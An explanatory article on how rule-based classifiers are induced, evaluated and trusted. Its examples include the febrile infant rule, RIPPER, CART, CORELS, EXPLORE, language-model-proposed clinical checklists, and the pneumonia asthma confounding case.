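# Rule-based classifiers in medical diagnosis, fraud detection and intrusion detection: what makes induced rules trustworthy in use

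## What induced rules are and what relying on them requires

A rule-based classifier uses if-then rules to sort cases, such as patients, accounts or network connections, into classes. There are usually two classes, such as "attack" and "normal". An expert can write the rules by hand, or an algorithm can find them by searching past cases with recorded outcomes. Rules found by an algorithm in this way are called induced rules. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, trace research on this kind of learning back to the 1970s. Hong and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Pattern Detection Tree for Symbolic Rule-Based Classification*, list medical diagnosis, financial fraud detection and intrusion detection (spotting attacks on computer networks) among its uses. The rules appeal largely because a doctor or an investigator can read them.

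Feverish babies make a good first example. Most babies under two months old who come to hospital with a fever have nothing dangerous, but some have a serious bacterial infection of the urinary tract, the blood or the lining of the brain. Kuppermann, Dayan and colleagues (2019), in *A Clinical Prediction Rule to Identify Febrile Infants 60 Days and Younger*, published a rule for picking out the babies at low risk:

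*If the urine test is negative, and the blood holds fewer than 4,090 neutrophils per microlitre, and procalcitonin is below 1.71 nanograms per millilitre, then predict low risk.*

Neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, and procalcitonin, a protein, both tend to rise in bacterial infections. Each of the three tests is a condition (also called a literal or a predictor), and the rule matches a baby only if all three conditions hold. If a baby fails any of them and no other rule matches, the default rule predicts "not low risk".

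The same logic can take other shapes. A decision tree asks one question at a time, and each path from the first question to an answer amounts to a rule:

- Urine positive: not low risk.
- Urine negative, neutrophils 4,090 or more: not low risk.
- Urine negative, neutrophils below 4,090, procalcitonin 1.71 or more: not low risk.
- Urine negative, neutrophils below 4,090, procalcitonin below 1.71: low risk.

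Every baby follows exactly one path, so the four rules never collide and the tree needs no default rule.

Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) point out in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* that any decision tree can also be written as a rule list, in which a program tries the rules in a fixed order and applies the first that matches. Here the list would be: if the urine is positive, not low risk; else if neutrophils are 4,090 or more, not low risk; else if procalcitonin is 1.71 or more, not low risk; else low risk. The lines are shorter than the tree's paths because each "else" implies that the earlier conditions were not met.

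Without the "else"s and their order, the lines become a rule set. A baby with infected urine and a high neutrophil count now matches two rules, which is harmless because both predict the same class. But if someone adds the rule "if the baby looks well, predict low risk", a well-looking baby with infected urine matches two rules that predict different classes. This conflict is called a negative overlap. The program needs a way to choose between the two predictions, and the rules do not show what it is.

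### Induced, hand-written and extracted rules

Rules that look alike can have different origins. Sirocchi and Verda (2025), in *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs*, distinguish rules derived from domain knowledge, from data, and from another model too complicated to read.

The infant rule is induced, meaning that an algorithm chose the cut-off of 4,090 because that number separated the babies in the data well. At the time of the 2019 paper, the rule was a research prototype. Its accuracy had been measured, but not the effects of using it in a hospital. Doctors have also written rules by hand for the same babies. The *Scoping review of clinical decision aids in the assessment and management* of feverish infants lists a 2021 rule from the American Academy of Pediatrics under expert consensus and evidence synthesis, with cut-offs that include a temperature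 below 38.5 °C and an age above 21 days. The review also lists the induced rule with cut-offs of 4,000 and 0.5 instead of 4,090 and 1.71. With these rounder, stricter cut-offs, more babies get tests, and the accuracy figures for the original cut-offs do not strictly apply.

A hand-written rule can fail because experts know more than they can put into words. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) compared hand-written and induced rules in an experimental system for 17 plant diseases. The hand-written rules came from plant pathologists who described how they diagnose, and a program induced the others from a few hundred diagnoses that pathologists had made. On 340 cases, the hand-written rules ranked the right disease first 71.8% of the time and the induced rules 97.6%. The right disease appeared somewhere among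 the suggested alternatives 96.9% of the time for the hand-written rules and 100% for the induced ones. So the experts' rules seldom missed the disease, but they ranked it poorly. Since the program had learned from pathologists' own diagnoses, the experts were probably better at diagnosing than at explaining how they did it. Induced rules avoid that problem, but they absorb whatever regularities the data contain, including accidental ones.

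An extracted rule approximates the output of an existing model. *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) tests a research prototype that reduces an ensemble, a large collection of decision trees whose outputs are combined, to a short list of rules. Across 23 datasets, the rules and the original ensemble gave the same answer in about 91% of new cases. If the ensemble makes the decisions and the rules are used to explain them, the explanation contradicts the actual decision in the other 9%. If the owner discards the ensemble and uses the rules to decide, the disagreement is harmless in itself, but the rules have to be accurate in their own right.

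Language models have begun to make the distinction between induced and hand-written rules less clear. Xu, Yang and colleagues describe a research prototype in *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) in which a language model receives statistical summaries of the patient data and thresholds suggested by medical knowledge, drafts rules as program code, and then makes small edits where they go wrong. A cut-off in the finished rules may therefore come from the patient data or from something like a textbook, and the rule looks the same either way. The prototype keeps valid earlier versions, which helps anyone trying to trace a cut-off's origin. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) limits the language model to proposing candidate rules, which are then accepted or rejected using statistical tests on held-out patients. Those rules are closer to induced ones because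 their acceptance depends on the data.

### Six measures from one table

The infant rule had a sensitivity of 97.7% and a specificity of 60.0% in the half of the study that tested it, according to a summary by the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP). Suppose that 100 of 1,000 feverish babies have a serious infection. That share is realistic, since *Risk-stratification in febrile infants 29 to 60 days old* (Noorbakhsh, Ramgopal and colleagues, 2022) gives a range of 8 to 13%. A baby is "flagged" if the classifier does not call it low risk, and counts are rounded to whole babies.

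| | Serious infection | No serious infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 98 | 360 | 458 |
| Not flagged (low risk) | 2 | 540 | 542 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

| Measure | What it is | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases that are truly positive | 100 of 1,000, 10% |
| Coverage | Share of cases that a rule matches | 542 of 1,000, 54.2% for the low-risk rule |
| Sensitivity | Share of truly positive cases that the classifier flags | 98 of 100, 98% |
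| Specificity | Share of truly negative cases that it leaves unflagged | 540 of 900, 60% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are truly positive | 98 of 458, 21.4% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged cases that are truly negative | 540 of 542, 99.6% |

WikEM's *PECARN Febrile Infant*, a page of notes on the study, also gives a negative predictive value of 99.6%. Medical papers call precision the positive predictive value.

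The list omits plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, because a classifier can score high on it without detecting anything. The infant rule gets 638 of 1,000 babies right. A classifier that declared every baby healthy would get 900 right and miss all 100 infections.

The sensitivity is also less certain than reporting it to one decimal place implies. Only infected babies count towards it, and the test half of the study probably had around ninety of them, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 91.3 to 99.6%. If the true sensitivity were 91.3%, the rule would miss about nine of the infections in the table. One in 61 babies sent home as low risk would then be seriously ill, compared with one in 271 at the central estimate.

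### Three uses, three kinds of difficulty

In diagnosis, a missed case can be fatal. *Prediction of Bacteremia and Bacterial Meningitis Among Febrile Infants* (2026) reports that fever in the first month of life is often the only sign of a life-threatening infection, and that most international guidelines recommend a lumbar puncture (a needle into the lower spine) for every feverish baby of 28 days or younger. The 360 false flags are therefore tolerable, and a doctor will look first at sensitivity and negative predictive value.

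In intrusion detection, by contrast, attacks are very rare among the events a system inspects. Suppose one event in 10,000 is an attack and a rule has the same sensitivity and specificity as the infant rule. In a million events, it would catch 98 of the 100 attacks and raise about 400,000 false alarms. Even with a specificity of 99%, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms along with the 98 real ones. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the rule, so it falls sharply here even though the rule is no worse than before.

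Fraudsters adapt to the rules used to detect them. If they work out that a bank checks transfers above some amount, they will send smaller ones, whereas publishing a cut-off for a baby's neutrophil count does not change the count. Hong and Chen argue that in problems such as credit fraud and intrusion detection, the positive cases often share a single underlying cause, so one high-precision rule is enough. That may well be true of one scheme while it lasts, but the rule becomes less reliable afterwards because of drift, a change over time in the cases or in what distinguishes them. Drift also occurs in hospitals and networks, but in fraud people cause it deliberately.

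### Four claims inside "this rule can be trusted"

People who say that a rule can be trusted may mean any of four things:

1. It holds in cases other than those that produced it.
2. It does not rest on a misleading pattern.
3. It means what a reader takes it to mean.
4. People decide better with it than without it.

Evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A rule nearly always looks better on the cases that produced it than on new ones. One of Obregon's datasets covers 90 patients whose warts were treated by freezing. An extracted rule predicts success for patients aged 50 or under whose treatment came within 8.125 months. The rule was right for all 33 training patients it matched, so the older of two extraction methods gave it a probability of 100%. Among new patients, it was right for six out of seven. Another rule in the same list was right for 22 out of 22 training patients but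 only six out of eight new ones. These numbers are tiny, but the likely cause is general. A learning program compares many candidate rules and keeps the ones with the best scores, some of which are due to luck.

Kuppermann and colleagues guarded against this by deriving their rule on 908 babies and testing it on another 913, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *PGY 4 Answer Key August 2019* (2019). But both groups came from the same study. External validation, which uses cases from other places or times, is a stricter test. Across the studies in the scoping review, the rule's sensitivity ranges from 88.4 to 98.8% and its specificity from 36.6 to 64%. At the lowest sensitivity, it would miss about 12 of the 100 infected babies in the table instead of two.

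Testing a rule on new cases does not reveal a misleading pattern if those cases share it. In the soybean system, the induced rule for purple seed stain has two alternatives, and the second requires only normal leaves, abnormal seed and normal seed size, with no mention of purple. Those conditions may have been enough to distinguish purple seed stain from the other 16 diseases in the study, and further cases of the same 17 would keep confirming the rule. But a disease outside the study that met the same conditions would be misdiagnosed as purple seed stain. Hong and Chen raise the same worry about medicine, where an algorithm usually uses only what is in the dataset and may learn patterns that make no clinical sense.

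Users can also misread a rule if they read it without the others. Letham and colleagues induced a rule list, also a research prototype, from 12,586 patients with an irregular heartbeat, 14% of whom had a stroke within a year. The first line gives patients over 60 with paralysis of one side of the body a stroke risk of 58.9%. The sixth gives patients aged 70 or under a risk of 4.6%, but it applies only to patients who match none of the first five lines. Someone who reads the sixth line alone would wrongly conclude that a 65-year-old with this paralysis has a 4.6% risk. The rules in a rule set have no order, but Siala and colleagues found that widely used learning tools produce sets with negative overlaps, where rules that predict different classes match the same case, so a rule that matches a case may still not decide it.

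Finding out whether people decide better with a rule requires studying the people who use it. The infant study also asked clinicians to estimate the chance of serious infection, and the AAFP's summary calls their estimates "not particularly accurate". A rule could therefore help, but doctors may ignore it or order the tests anyway. For this reason, *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) ranks impact studies, which measure whether decisions and care improve, as the highest level of evidence. A rule that has only been derived is at the lowest level, and the paper advises against using it clinically except, arguably, where it serves a single setting. The Ottawa Ankle Rule, an induced rule widely used in emergency departments, has reached the upper levels, with evidence that it reduced both X-rays and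 costs.

Readability alone establishes none of the four claims, and researchers dispute how much it helps the people who use the rules. It lets people inspect the rules, but inspection can miss errors even in ten short lines. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Rules for Heart Disease Prediction*, Alaswad, Aljaddouh and colleagues (2026) had two language models write rule lists from patient records, as a research prototype, and printed both lists in full. They call the rules highly interpretable and in line with medical intuition. In their coding, 1 means heart disease and 0 means no heart disease. But one rule in the GPT-4o list returns 0 for patients with marked ST depression, a change in the heart trace under exercise that doctors treat as a warning of disease. Another returns 0 for patients with one type of chest pain who also get angina on exertion. The most likely explanation is that the two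 classes were reversed in the data behind these rules. There is a hint of the same problem in the scores, since working back from them gives 29 positive cases among the 61 test patients for the conventional classifiers and 33 for the language models' rules. This makes it hard to interpret the main comparison, 80.3% accuracy for the better rule list against 90.2% for the best conventional classifier.

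## How rules are learned from data, and what each choice costs

Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient can form about 3.5 billion rules, because a rule can require each fact, forbid it or ignore it. Hospital records hold far more than twenty facts, and many are numbers with hundreds of possible cut-offs. Most learning algorithms therefore use a greedy search, which builds a rule one condition at a time and keeps the best-scoring condition at each step without looking ahead. This is fast, but the result depends on how the algorithm scores a condition, and the usual scores do not reflect whether a missed infection is worse than an unnecessary test.

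### RIPPER

Cohen (1995), in *Fast Effective Rule Induction*, introduced RIPPER, a greedy algorithm that recent studies still use for comparison and that researchers have also run on records of network connections. With two classes, RIPPER writes rules only for the rarer one, and the default rule predicts the other. It works as follows:

1. Divide the cases at random into a growing set (two thirds) and a pruning set (one third).
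2. Grow a rule. Start with no conditions, so that the rule matches everything, and add the condition with the highest information gain. For a measurement such as a neutrophil count, the candidates are "at most x" and "at least x" for every value x in the data. Continue until the rule matches no negative cases in the growing set.
3. Prune the rule. Try deleting the last condition, the last two and so on, and keep the version that scores best on the pruning set.
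4. Remove every case that the rule matches, and go back to step 1 with the rest.
5. Stop when no positive cases remain or when new rules make the whole description too long.
6. Revisit each rule. Build one replacement from scratch and another by extending the existing rule, and keep the best of the three.

A rule that is perfect on the growing set often fits quirks of those cases, so step 3 uses different ones. RIPPER's pruning score is (p − n)/(p + n), where p and n are the numbers of positive and negative cases the rule matches in the pruning set. Suppose a rule with three conditions matches four positives and two negatives, for a score of 0.33. Without its last condition, it matches nine positives and three negatives and scores 0.5. Without its last two, it matches twelve of each and scores 0. RIPPER keeps the version with two conditions because it scores highest.

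The stopping test in step 5 counts the bits needed to write down the rules and a list of the cases they get wrong. A good rule shortens this description because it saves more bits on the list of exceptions than it takes to state. RIPPER stops when the total is more than 64 bits above the shortest so far, and then deletes any rule whose removal shortens the description. Stating a rule takes more bits when there were more conditions to choose from. By Cohen's formula, naming two conditions takes about 10 bits with 1,000 candidates and about 7 with 100.

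Cohen compared C4.5rules, the established rule learner of the time, with a version of RIPPER that runs its last step twice. RIPPER's error rate was lower or equal on 22 of 37 problems. Its main advantage was speed. On an artificial problem with 500,000 cases, it needed 61 minutes of computing time, while Cohen extrapolated that C4.5rules would need about 79 years.

The growing step decides most of what a rule will look like. Its score, as Weka's *Class JRip*, the documentation of a free version of RIPPER, gives it, is

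gain = p × [log₂(p/t) − log₂(P/T)]

where T and P are the total and positive cases that the rule matches before the new condition, and t and p are the same counts afterwards. Take a growing set of 100 cases, 20 of them positive, and two candidate conditions, A and B.

| | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases matched | 30 | 12 |
| Positive cases among them | 15 | 10 |
| Precision | 50% | 83% |
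| Sensitivity | 75% | 50% |
| Information gain | 15 × 1.32 = 19.8 | 10 × 2.06 = 20.6 |
| Information gain if each positive counts twice | 30.0 | 28.9 |

RIPPER picks B by a narrow margin, although B finds five fewer positives, because the formula takes into account purity as well as the number of positives found. RIPPER will look for the other ten positives with its next rules. But if B becomes a finished rule on its own, those ten remain among 78 negatives, and any rule that finds them will probably be based on a handful of cases.

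Cases that match no rule go to the default rule, and these can be most of the data. Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, ran RIPPER on twelve datasets and found that its rules matched 31% of test cases on average. They regard this as a serious defect because the remaining cases get a decision without a rule that explains it. The figure is partly low by design, since if 20% of cases are positive, a perfect set of rules for the positive class covers exactly 20%. The missing explanation still matters to a patient who asks why the program called her low risk, because the only answer is that none of the high-risk rules matched her.

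### Recursive partitioning

Recursive partitioning, a common method for deriving clinical decision rules, grows a decision tree. The research network PECARN used it to derive both the infant rule and its head-injury rules. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard greedy version, in which the program tries every cut-off for every measurement and splits the cases at the one that best separates the classes. It repeats this search within each of the two resulting groups, stopping when a group contains only one class or the tree reaches a size limit. Each final group, or leaf, predicts the class of the majority of its cases.

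CART, a widely used version from 1984, measures separation by Gini impurity. This is the chance that two cases drawn at random from a group belong to different classes, if the first is put back before the second is drawn. For the 100 cases above, the impurity is 0.32. Splitting on A lowers the average to 0.243 and splitting on B lowers it to 0.211, so CART also picks B.

Counting errors directly can miss a useful split. In the example, the best prediction without a split is "negative" for everyone, which makes 20 errors. Splitting on A gives one leaf with 15 positives and 15 negatives and another with 5 positives and 65 negatives, so the tree still makes 20 errors, whatever the first leaf predicts. But the split has put three quarters of the positives in less than a third of the cases, where a second question could separate them from the negatives. A greedy program that counted errors would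 often stop before reaching that question.

The program usually grows the tree too large and then prunes it, applying a penalty for each leaf. It chooses the size of the penalty by testing trees of different sizes on cases not used to grow them.

A poor first choice does more harm in a decision tree than in RIPPER. Every case goes through the tree's first test, so every rule read from the tree includes that test as a condition. In RIPPER, a poor first rule affects only the cases it removes from the training data.

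### Making a missed case cost more

Everything so far treats a missed infection and a needless test as equally bad. The simplest way to change that is to give positive cases more weight by counting each one more than once, which Weka's version of RIPPER allows. In the example, counting each positive twice gives A a gain of 30.0 and B a gain of 28.9, so RIPPER now picks A instead of B, and A finds more of the positives.

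The weight does not correspond exactly to how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. As finished rules, A misses 5 positives and raises 15 false alarms, while B misses 10 and raises 2, so A is better if a missed case is more than 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. But RIPPER's information gain switches to A at a weight of 1.4, and CART's Gini impurity switches only at about 2.9. Someone who believes a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm and enters a weight of 2 therefore gets A from RIPPER, although B would be better. Later conditions may correct this, but it is safer to try several weights and compare the finished rules' sensitivity and specificity on new cases than to rely on a single weight set to the believed ratio.

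In a tree, the relative seriousness of missed cases and false alarms also affects the label of each leaf. The group that fails condition A has 5 positives and 65 negatives, so a majority vote labels it negative. If a missed case is more than 13 times as serious as a false alarm, it is better to label the group positive. Both leaves then predict the same thing, so splitting on A changes no predictions by itself, and the tree needs further splits to isolate a group with hardly any positives. Rules for ruling out dangerous illness, such as the infant rule with its three conditions, tend to look like this.

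Hong and Chen include a penalty for wrong matches in the search goal. Their research prototype looks for a single induced rule that maximises the number of cases matched minus w times the number matched wrongly. Of two candidate conditions, A scores 15 and B scores 10 when w = 1, but A scores 0 and B scores 8 when w = 2. Raising w favours B because it increases the penalty for false alarms, not for missed cases. That may suit a fraud team that can investigate only a few accounts a day, but it would be dangerous in a hospital.

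### Searching for the best list

A greedy program cannot take back an early choice that later turns out badly. Two newer approaches compare whole rule lists instead.

Letham and colleagues learned their stroke list with a method called Bayesian rule lists. The program collects short combinations of conditions that match enough patients. It then moves through thousands of possible lists by adding, removing and swapping lines at random, spending most of its time on lists that fit the outcomes well and are roughly the length the user asked for. Each line's probability has an uncertainty range.

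CORELS, which Angelino and colleagues published in 2018, finds a rule list that provably minimizes the error rate plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, an empty list scores 0.20 in the example, a list containing only A scores 0.21, and a list containing only B scores 0.13, the best of the three. Checking every list would take far too long, so CORELS uses branch-and-bound search. Later rules can't undo the errors made by a list's opening rules. If those errors and the penalties so far already add up to more than the score of the best complete list found, the program can discard every list that begins that way.

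CORELS's proof of optimality covers only the training cases and conditions the program received. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* notes that CORELS works on measurements already converted to yes-or-no form. If someone has split the neutrophil count at 5,000 and 10,000, CORELS cannot discover that a cutoff of 4,090 works better.

Van der Linden and colleagues compared greedy trees with provably optimal ones on 109 real datasets and found the optimal trees smaller and more accurate on average. Some researchers have argued that a thorough search for the best model is more likely to fit noise, but in this comparison the optimal trees were less prone to do so, as long as the team tuned the size limit properly. With plenty of data and no limit on depth, greedy trees could match or beat the optimal ones on accuracy, but only by growing much larger. For someone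 who has to read the rules, the smaller size is probably a better reason than accuracy to accept the extra computing.

### Few cases and many candidates

Condition B's precision of 83% is based on 12 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 52 to 98%. Condition A's interval, based on 30 cases, runs from 31 to 69%. Information gain does not account for this uncertainty. Neither does RIPPER's pruning score, which is perfect for a rule that matches one case and classifies it correctly.

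The usual correction adds two imaginary cases, one positive and one negative, before calculating precision. Weka's version of RIPPER does this when pruning, with the formula (p + 1)/(p + n + 2). One right out of one then counts as 67%, two out of two as 75%, and B's ten out of twelve as 79%, while 1,000 out of 1,001 barely changes. Bayesian rule lists give the same formula if every probability is assumed equally likely at the start. When positives are rare, adding one case of each class makes the estimate too high, and it makes more sense to split the two cases in proportion to the base rate. At a base rate of 20%, one out of one would then count as 47%.

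A good rule can also look bad when it matches few cases in the pruning set. A rule that is right 70% of the time and matches five cases has a 16% chance of getting most of them wrong. Among ten such rules, the chance that at least one does so is 83%. RIPPER's predecessor, IREP, stopped learning at the first rule with an error rate above 50%, and Cohen found that it often stopped too soon for this reason. He replaced that test with one based on description length. Weka's version uses description length but also applies the 50% test unless the user switches it off, so that setting is worth checking when looking for rare patterns.

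Another safeguard is to require each rule to cover a minimum number of cases. CORELS has such a minimum built in. With a penalty of 0.01 for each rule, a rule that matches fewer than 1% of cases cannot remove enough errors to offset the penalty. Weka's default minimum is a total weight of two, which is very low. If each positive case counts twice, a single positive patient is enough to meet it.

The other trap comes from the size of the search. Suppose one case in five is positive and a program tries 1,000 conditions unrelated to the outcome, each matching ten cases. A typical condition will match two positives, but about six of the 1,000 will match at least six positives by chance, and the program will keep those. Real searches are often larger. Twenty blood measurements in a growing set of 600 patients yield up to 24,000 candidate conditions for the first step.

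The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted risk of a false finding by the number of candidates. If a researcher had chosen one condition in advance, five positives out of ten would be significant at the usual 5% level. With the correction, the best of 1,000 conditions needs nine out of ten. The correction is too strict when many candidates are nearly identical, such as "neutrophils at least 4,090" and "neutrophils at least 4,100". A fairer test then is to shuffle the outcomes randomly among the patients, rerun the whole search, and repeat both steps many times to see how good the best rule looks by chance alone.

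Cases that played no part in the search give the most direct check. *University of South Florida's RIPPER*, a set of lecture slides, justifies the pruning set on these grounds. But RIPPER uses the pruning set to choose between shortened versions of each rule, and then again when it builds replacements, so by the end the scores on that set are too good as well. An unbiased error rate requires a third group of cases that the program uses only once, after all the choices are final.

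### What short rules give up in accuracy

Most comparisons in medicine use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A yes-or-no rule produces only two scores, so its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. The measure therefore favours models that rank patients finely, which is useful only if the user needs a ranking.

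EXPLORE, a research prototype, searches exhaustively for the best short rule. Rijnbeek and Kors described the original algorithm in *Finding a Short and Accurate Decision Rule in Disjunctive Normal Form*. Each rule consists of alternatives joined by "or", and each alternative consists of conditions joined by "and". EXPLORE uses a separate validation set to choose the rule's length. Users can set performance constraints beforehand that let the program skip parts of the search. Compared with eight other rule learners, EXPLORE produced much smaller rules with comparable or better performance, but it required heavy computation.

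The later study *EXPLORE* sped the algorithm up and tested it against seven others on five prediction tasks in the records of Dutch general practices. Random forests and XGBoost, both tree ensembles, and LASSO, a weighted sum of patient characteristics, consistently had the best AUROC. Single decision trees and EXPLORE came next. RIPPER and GOSDT-G, a method based on optimal trees, were in the weakest group. EXPLORE's rules used at most five predictors and were far simpler than the models that outperformed them. Those models were not all black boxes, since a person can also read LASSO's weighted sum, although it may be long.

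How much accuracy a short rule loses depends on the task, as Markus, Kors and colleagues (2024) conclude from several studies, including earlier work on EXPLORE, in *Trade-offs in the design of explainable prediction models for health care*. The loss also varies outside medicine. *XNNTab (2025)*, a paper on readable neural networks, compares single decision trees with XGBoost on seven datasets using macro F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and sensitivity and gives each class equal weight. XGBoost scored higher on all seven. The gap ranged from 0.015 (0.735 against 0.750) to 0.190 (0.448 against 0.638) and averaged about 0.07. On two of the datasets, the single tree beat the random forest. A single tree can be large, so a rule with five conditions might have lost more.

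Developers would benefit from knowing in advance which kind of task they have. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven readable classification methods, with no black-box models, on 79 datasets and found no stable ranking. Features of a dataset, such as its size or how unbalanced its classes are, did not reliably predict which method would perform best. Methods that search for small models also took considerably longer to train. A developer therefore has to train a short rule set and a strong black-box model on the same data and compare the results.

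Accepting slightly lower accuracy can give a much wider choice of rules. For each task, *EXPLORE* found between 1,381 and 20,320 rules that performed almost as well as the best one. A hospital could choose one that uses cheaper tests or makes more sense to its doctors. But the rules varied widely in how well they held up on new data, so rules that perform almost equally on the original records are not necessarily interchangeable. With so many close alternatives, there is also no particular reason to treat the conditions in the best rule as the "real" predictors of the disease.

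### A language model that proposes rules

If most candidates in a large search are nonsense, proposing fewer and better ones can reduce the risk of choosing one that only looks good by chance. In January 2026, *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* introduced AgentScore, a research prototype that uses a language model to propose candidates. It produces a checklist in which each condition that holds adds one point, and a patient with enough points counts as high risk.

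The language model, GPT-5 in the main experiments, receives a description of the dataset and summary statistics, but no individual patient records. It proposes conditions of permitted kinds, such as cut-offs, ratios of two measurements or changes over time. An ordinary program then tests each condition on patient data and rejects it if its AUROC falls below a deliberately low minimum or if it picks out largely the same positive patients as a condition already accepted. Screening by AUROC suits a checklist better than information gain would. In the earlier example, condition A has an AUROC of 0.78 and B has 0.74, so the condition that finds more of the positives ranks higher.

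A second language model removes conditions that make no clinical sense but cannot add or change any. A third proposes checklists from the remaining conditions and revises them using the scores the program calculates for them. The program also sets how many points count as high risk, by maximising sensitivity plus specificity. This weights a percentage point of sensitivity the same as a percentage point of specificity, so a hospital that considers missed cases worse than false alarms would have to set its own threshold.

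One finished checklist predicts death in people with cystic fibrosis, an inherited lung disease. It relies heavily on FEV1, the amount of air a person can blow out in one second, as a percentage of the normal value. A patient gets one point for each of the following, and two points mean high risk:

- FEV1 has fallen by at least 15% from its best value in five years.
- FEV1 is 50% or less.
- FEV1 is 30% or less.
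- The patient has had at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital or 20 at home.

Anyone with an FEV1 of 30% or less also satisfies the line above it in the checklist, and so reaches two points on that measurement alone. Doctors already use an FEV1 below 30% as a simple warning sign, and the paper compares the checklist with it. The checklist catches everyone the old criterion catches, plus anyone who reaches two points in other ways, so it raises at least as many false alarms.

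Across eight prediction tasks in two American hospital databases, AgentScore had an average AUROC of 0.71. That beat three other methods for learning simple scores (0.68, 0.66 and 0.62) and came close to logistic regression (0.72) and decision trees (0.73). AgentScore's AUROC ranged from 0.59 on one cancer task to 0.81 on one heart task. The comparison included no black-box models, and according to the paper, AgentScore is not expected to beat them consistently. AgentScore's checklists also had a higher AUROC than established clinical scores in two tests on patients from other institutions. One of these tests used the cystic fibrosis checklist's British data for training and Canadian patients for testing.

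The testing program matters more to these results than the language model's medical knowledge does. When a language model wrote the checklist alone, without feedback or tests on data, the average AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.59. Dropping only the rounds of revision lowered it to 0.69. In the main experiments, GPT-5 may have learned from published studies of the same patients, since both hospital databases are open to researchers. Holding some patients back for the final test would not reveal this. The tests at other institutions are therefore more persuasive, at least where the data are harder to obtain.

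In the same study, 18 clinicians from six countries compared four of the checklists with scores from FasterRisk, a rival method that gives conditions different numbers of points. They preferred to deploy AgentScore's version in 81% of the comparisons. They were told to assume that both predicted equally well, so their answers concern the format, and none of them used a checklist on a patient.

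## Reading the rules for patterns that will mislead

In the 1990s, researchers on a project based in Pittsburgh tried to predict which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals, of whom 10.86% died. The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a neural network, which nobody could read, and a set of induced rules. All were research prototypes, and the researchers hoped to test one in a clinical trial.

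From one of the project's datasets, the rule learner produced this:

*If the patient has a history of asthma, then predict a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.*

The story comes from Rich Caruana, who worked on the project. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that the pattern was real. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so they usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that asthmatics probably notice breathing trouble earlier and reach a doctor sooner.

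A rule can mislead because of confounding, where a pattern in the data has a different cause from the one it suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pneumonia kills 20% of asthmatics who stay at home, 5% of asthmatics in intensive care and 11% of other patients. If doctors send every asthmatic to intensive care, the records show a death rate of 5% for asthmatics and 11% for other patients. A rule induced from these records can therefore label asthmatics low-risk, although treatment is the reason fewer of them died. Testing the rule on held-out patients does not expose the problem, because doctors treated them the same way. But if a hospital follows the rule and sends 1,000 asthmatics home, 200 of them die instead of 50.

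The project team knew about the general problem. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner and points out that the data covered hospital patients only. Anyone using the rules to send people home has to assume that a patient who does well in hospital would do equally well outside it. The project's clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients labelled low risk. One rule set met this target. It labelled 35% of the test patients low risk, and 15 of those 1,521 patients died. That is a good result for predicting deaths in hospital, but it does not test the assumption. The paper lists asthma among its variables but does not mention the asthma rule.

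### Why the team rejected the neural network

If the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the neural network had almost certainly found it too. The team knew of ways to correct the network for asthma but, according to Caruana and colleagues, worried that they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have appeared to be at low risk because they received intensive treatment. The team instead chose logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of patient characteristics. That model had also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, but someone could fix this by changing one weight.

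The team gave up little accuracy by being careful, though the usual telling makes the loss sound large. On the 14,199 patients, the neural network's AUROC was only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's. Caruana and colleagues give AUROCs of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset, but those figures match *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), a later paper on a different group of 2,287 patients. The rule learner in that study scored 0.851 against the network's 0.863, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Logistic regression had scored 0.828 with fewer training cases before dropping to 0.774, so its low figure may come from how it selected variables. The case is therefore weak evidence about what to do when a black box is much more accurate.

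### What the rules did not show

About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to data from the same 14,199 patients. This kind of model adds up a contribution from each variable, and a graph for each variable shows how much each value raises or lowers the risk. Theirs had 46 graphs for single variables and ten for pairs. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (AUROC 0.858 against 0.843), and a person could still read and edit it.

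The asthma graph again showed asthma appearing to lower the risk of death. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower it, and nobody on the original project had recognised those patterns. In his 2017 account, Caruana names chest pain and heart disease, and says the rule learner had found no rules about them. He believes the neural network had learned both patterns.

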